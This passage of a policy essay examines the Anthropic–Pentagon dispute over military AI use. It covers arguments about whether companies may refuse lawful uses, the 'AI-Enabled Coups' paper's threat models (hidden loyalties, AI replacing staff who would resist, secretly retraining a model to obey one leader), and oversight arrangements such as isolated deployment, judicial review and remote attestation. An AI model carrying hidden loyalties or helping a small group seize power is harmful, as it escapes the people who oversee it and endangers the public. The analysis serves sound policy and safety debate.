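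A leak of model weights would be harder to contain than the leak of EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry. Microsoft was able to patch Windows before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, but a developer cannot patch a stolen model.

### Who may refuse whom

Who holds a model's weights does not settle who should decide how the model is used. The case for letting a company refuse is that governments have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people can say no. In *Anthropic and the Department of War*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) relates this to Amodei's argument for keeping a human in the loop when weapons fire, since a soldier might refuse or report an illegal order. If models do the work of soldiers, analysts and clerks, that check disappears unless the model or its maker can refuse. Mowshowitz compares AI to a hired professional, who may turn down a job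 on legal or ethical grounds.

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote that the United States would "functionally cease to be a republic" if the executive branch could use near-future AI for any purpose with no restrictions. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called Anthropic's refusal "a beautiful act of integrity and principle," according to Fortune (2026).

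This position is easiest to defend when the government asks for something illegal. Anthropic was also refusing lawful uses, and someone has to decide which lawful uses are abusive. Ball thought it made sense that only the Constitution and the law should limit the military, and that a private company regulating the military's use of AI "doesn't sound quite right." He wanted the Pentagon to cancel the contract and buy from someone else. That would leave both sides free to refuse a deal, but it fails if only one company has the model the government needs. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* also objects to force on practical grounds, because companies and scientists help the military out of a belief that they are working for the good guys, and threats destroy that belief.

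The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post that "we will not let ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) quotes the post. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, argued on democratic grounds, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also pointed out that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are hard to define, so whoever interprets them holds real power.

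Thompson calls Luckey's argument good but makes a blunter one. He says international law works only when someone has the force to impose it, and nuclear weapons change what other countries can do to the state that has them. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a power base that could rival the state, which no government would tolerate. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position and leave decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he thinks Congress should pass new laws on AI surveillance.

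Gruber read the essay as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it a "full-throated case for fascism." Birchtree, a technology blog, objected that Thompson was defending a government that makes a private company do whatever the government wants. Thompson is probably right about how powerful states behave. But predicting that a government will use force does not show that it should, and he concedes that current models do not rival the US military. His argument also supports limiting a company's independence more than it supports giving the executive branch unlimited use of the company's models. Congress, which Gruber called the absent party, passed no law on the two disputed uses, so in practice a subordinate Anthropic would have taken its instructions from Hegseth.

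A third group distrusts both governments and AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could use AI systems loyal only to them in place of staff who might resist. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that matter in a coup, such as hacking or planning. A head of state or the head of an AI company could do any of these. The paper recommends rules against models helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent parties. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, likewise refuse to treat one company as more ethical than another and want to "renovate our democratic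 structures."

This is the most convincing of the three positions because it addresses both Ball's fear and Thompson's. A government with its own copy of the weights could secretly retrain the model to obey one leader, and a developer with the only copy could secretly retrain it to obey its chief executive. But giving the weights to several parties would create more places to steal them from. The parties can avoid that problem by sharing the use of the model and the right to inspect how others use it.

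### Use without a copy

For most purposes, a government needs a model's answers, not its weights. Officials can already test models before release without having the weights, and several arrangements would allow the same kind of access for other work.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Who could notice misuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model | Answers | The developer | The developer can see sensitive questions and cut off service |
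| The developer's staff run it on isolated machines in a government building | Answers, in private | The staff, if they may read the logs | The staff could stop work in a crisis |
| The government runs an installed copy | Answers, in private | Only the government | Officials might copy or retrain the model |
| A judge approves a transfer of the weights | The weights | The judge, if someone reports it | Nobody can take the copy back |

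Isolated machines in a government building seem the best compromise for classified work. Staff with security clearances could keep the weights from leaving, and officials would not have to send their questions to a company. But the Pentagon would still depend on a supplier. Albergotti reported an argument in December 2025 in which Michael asked what Anthropic would do if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its model could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic. The company called that "patently false" and said that every draft contract had allowed missile defense. Whichever account is right, a military cannot build its defenses on a service that may stop without warning.

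A contract could deal with much of this. The developer could promise to keep an installed model running for a fixed period, say a year, after any disagreement, and reserve the right to refuse the next version. The government would have time to change suppliers, and the developer would not have to indefinitely support a use it rejects.

Judges could approve the more dangerous requests, such as a transfer of the weights or a version without safeguards. The developer could argue against the request, and the government would have to show that supervised use was not enough. In the Apple case, by contrast, Judge Pym heard only from the government and did not know that a vendor had nearly found a way into Farook's phone. Court review need not delay urgent requests. Federal wiretap law, for example, lets officials begin listening in some emergencies and seek approval within 48 hours. A similar rule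 for AI should cover use of the model but not copying, because a judge who refused approval two days later could stop the use but not retrieve a copy.

A judge is poorly placed to monitor what happens after approving a request. People who can read the logs every week, such as an agency's inspector general and congressional committee staff, would be better suited to monitoring, with help from engineers. They could use remote attestation to check which version of the model was running. They would need the power to stop a use as well as report it. Outsiders would still have to trust them, since they would work in secret.

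Congress would have to create that power. Lawfare complained in February that a defense secretary and a startup's chief executive were settling the military's use of AI through "bilateral haggling," as Albergotti relayed. A statute could say which uses are forbidden, so that the country would not have to trust Hegseth or Amodei to decide. It should also draw the overseers from more than one branch of government. Both agencies that would have held the Clipper chip's keys answered to the president, and a panel set up the same way would not restrain a president who wanted to misuse a model.
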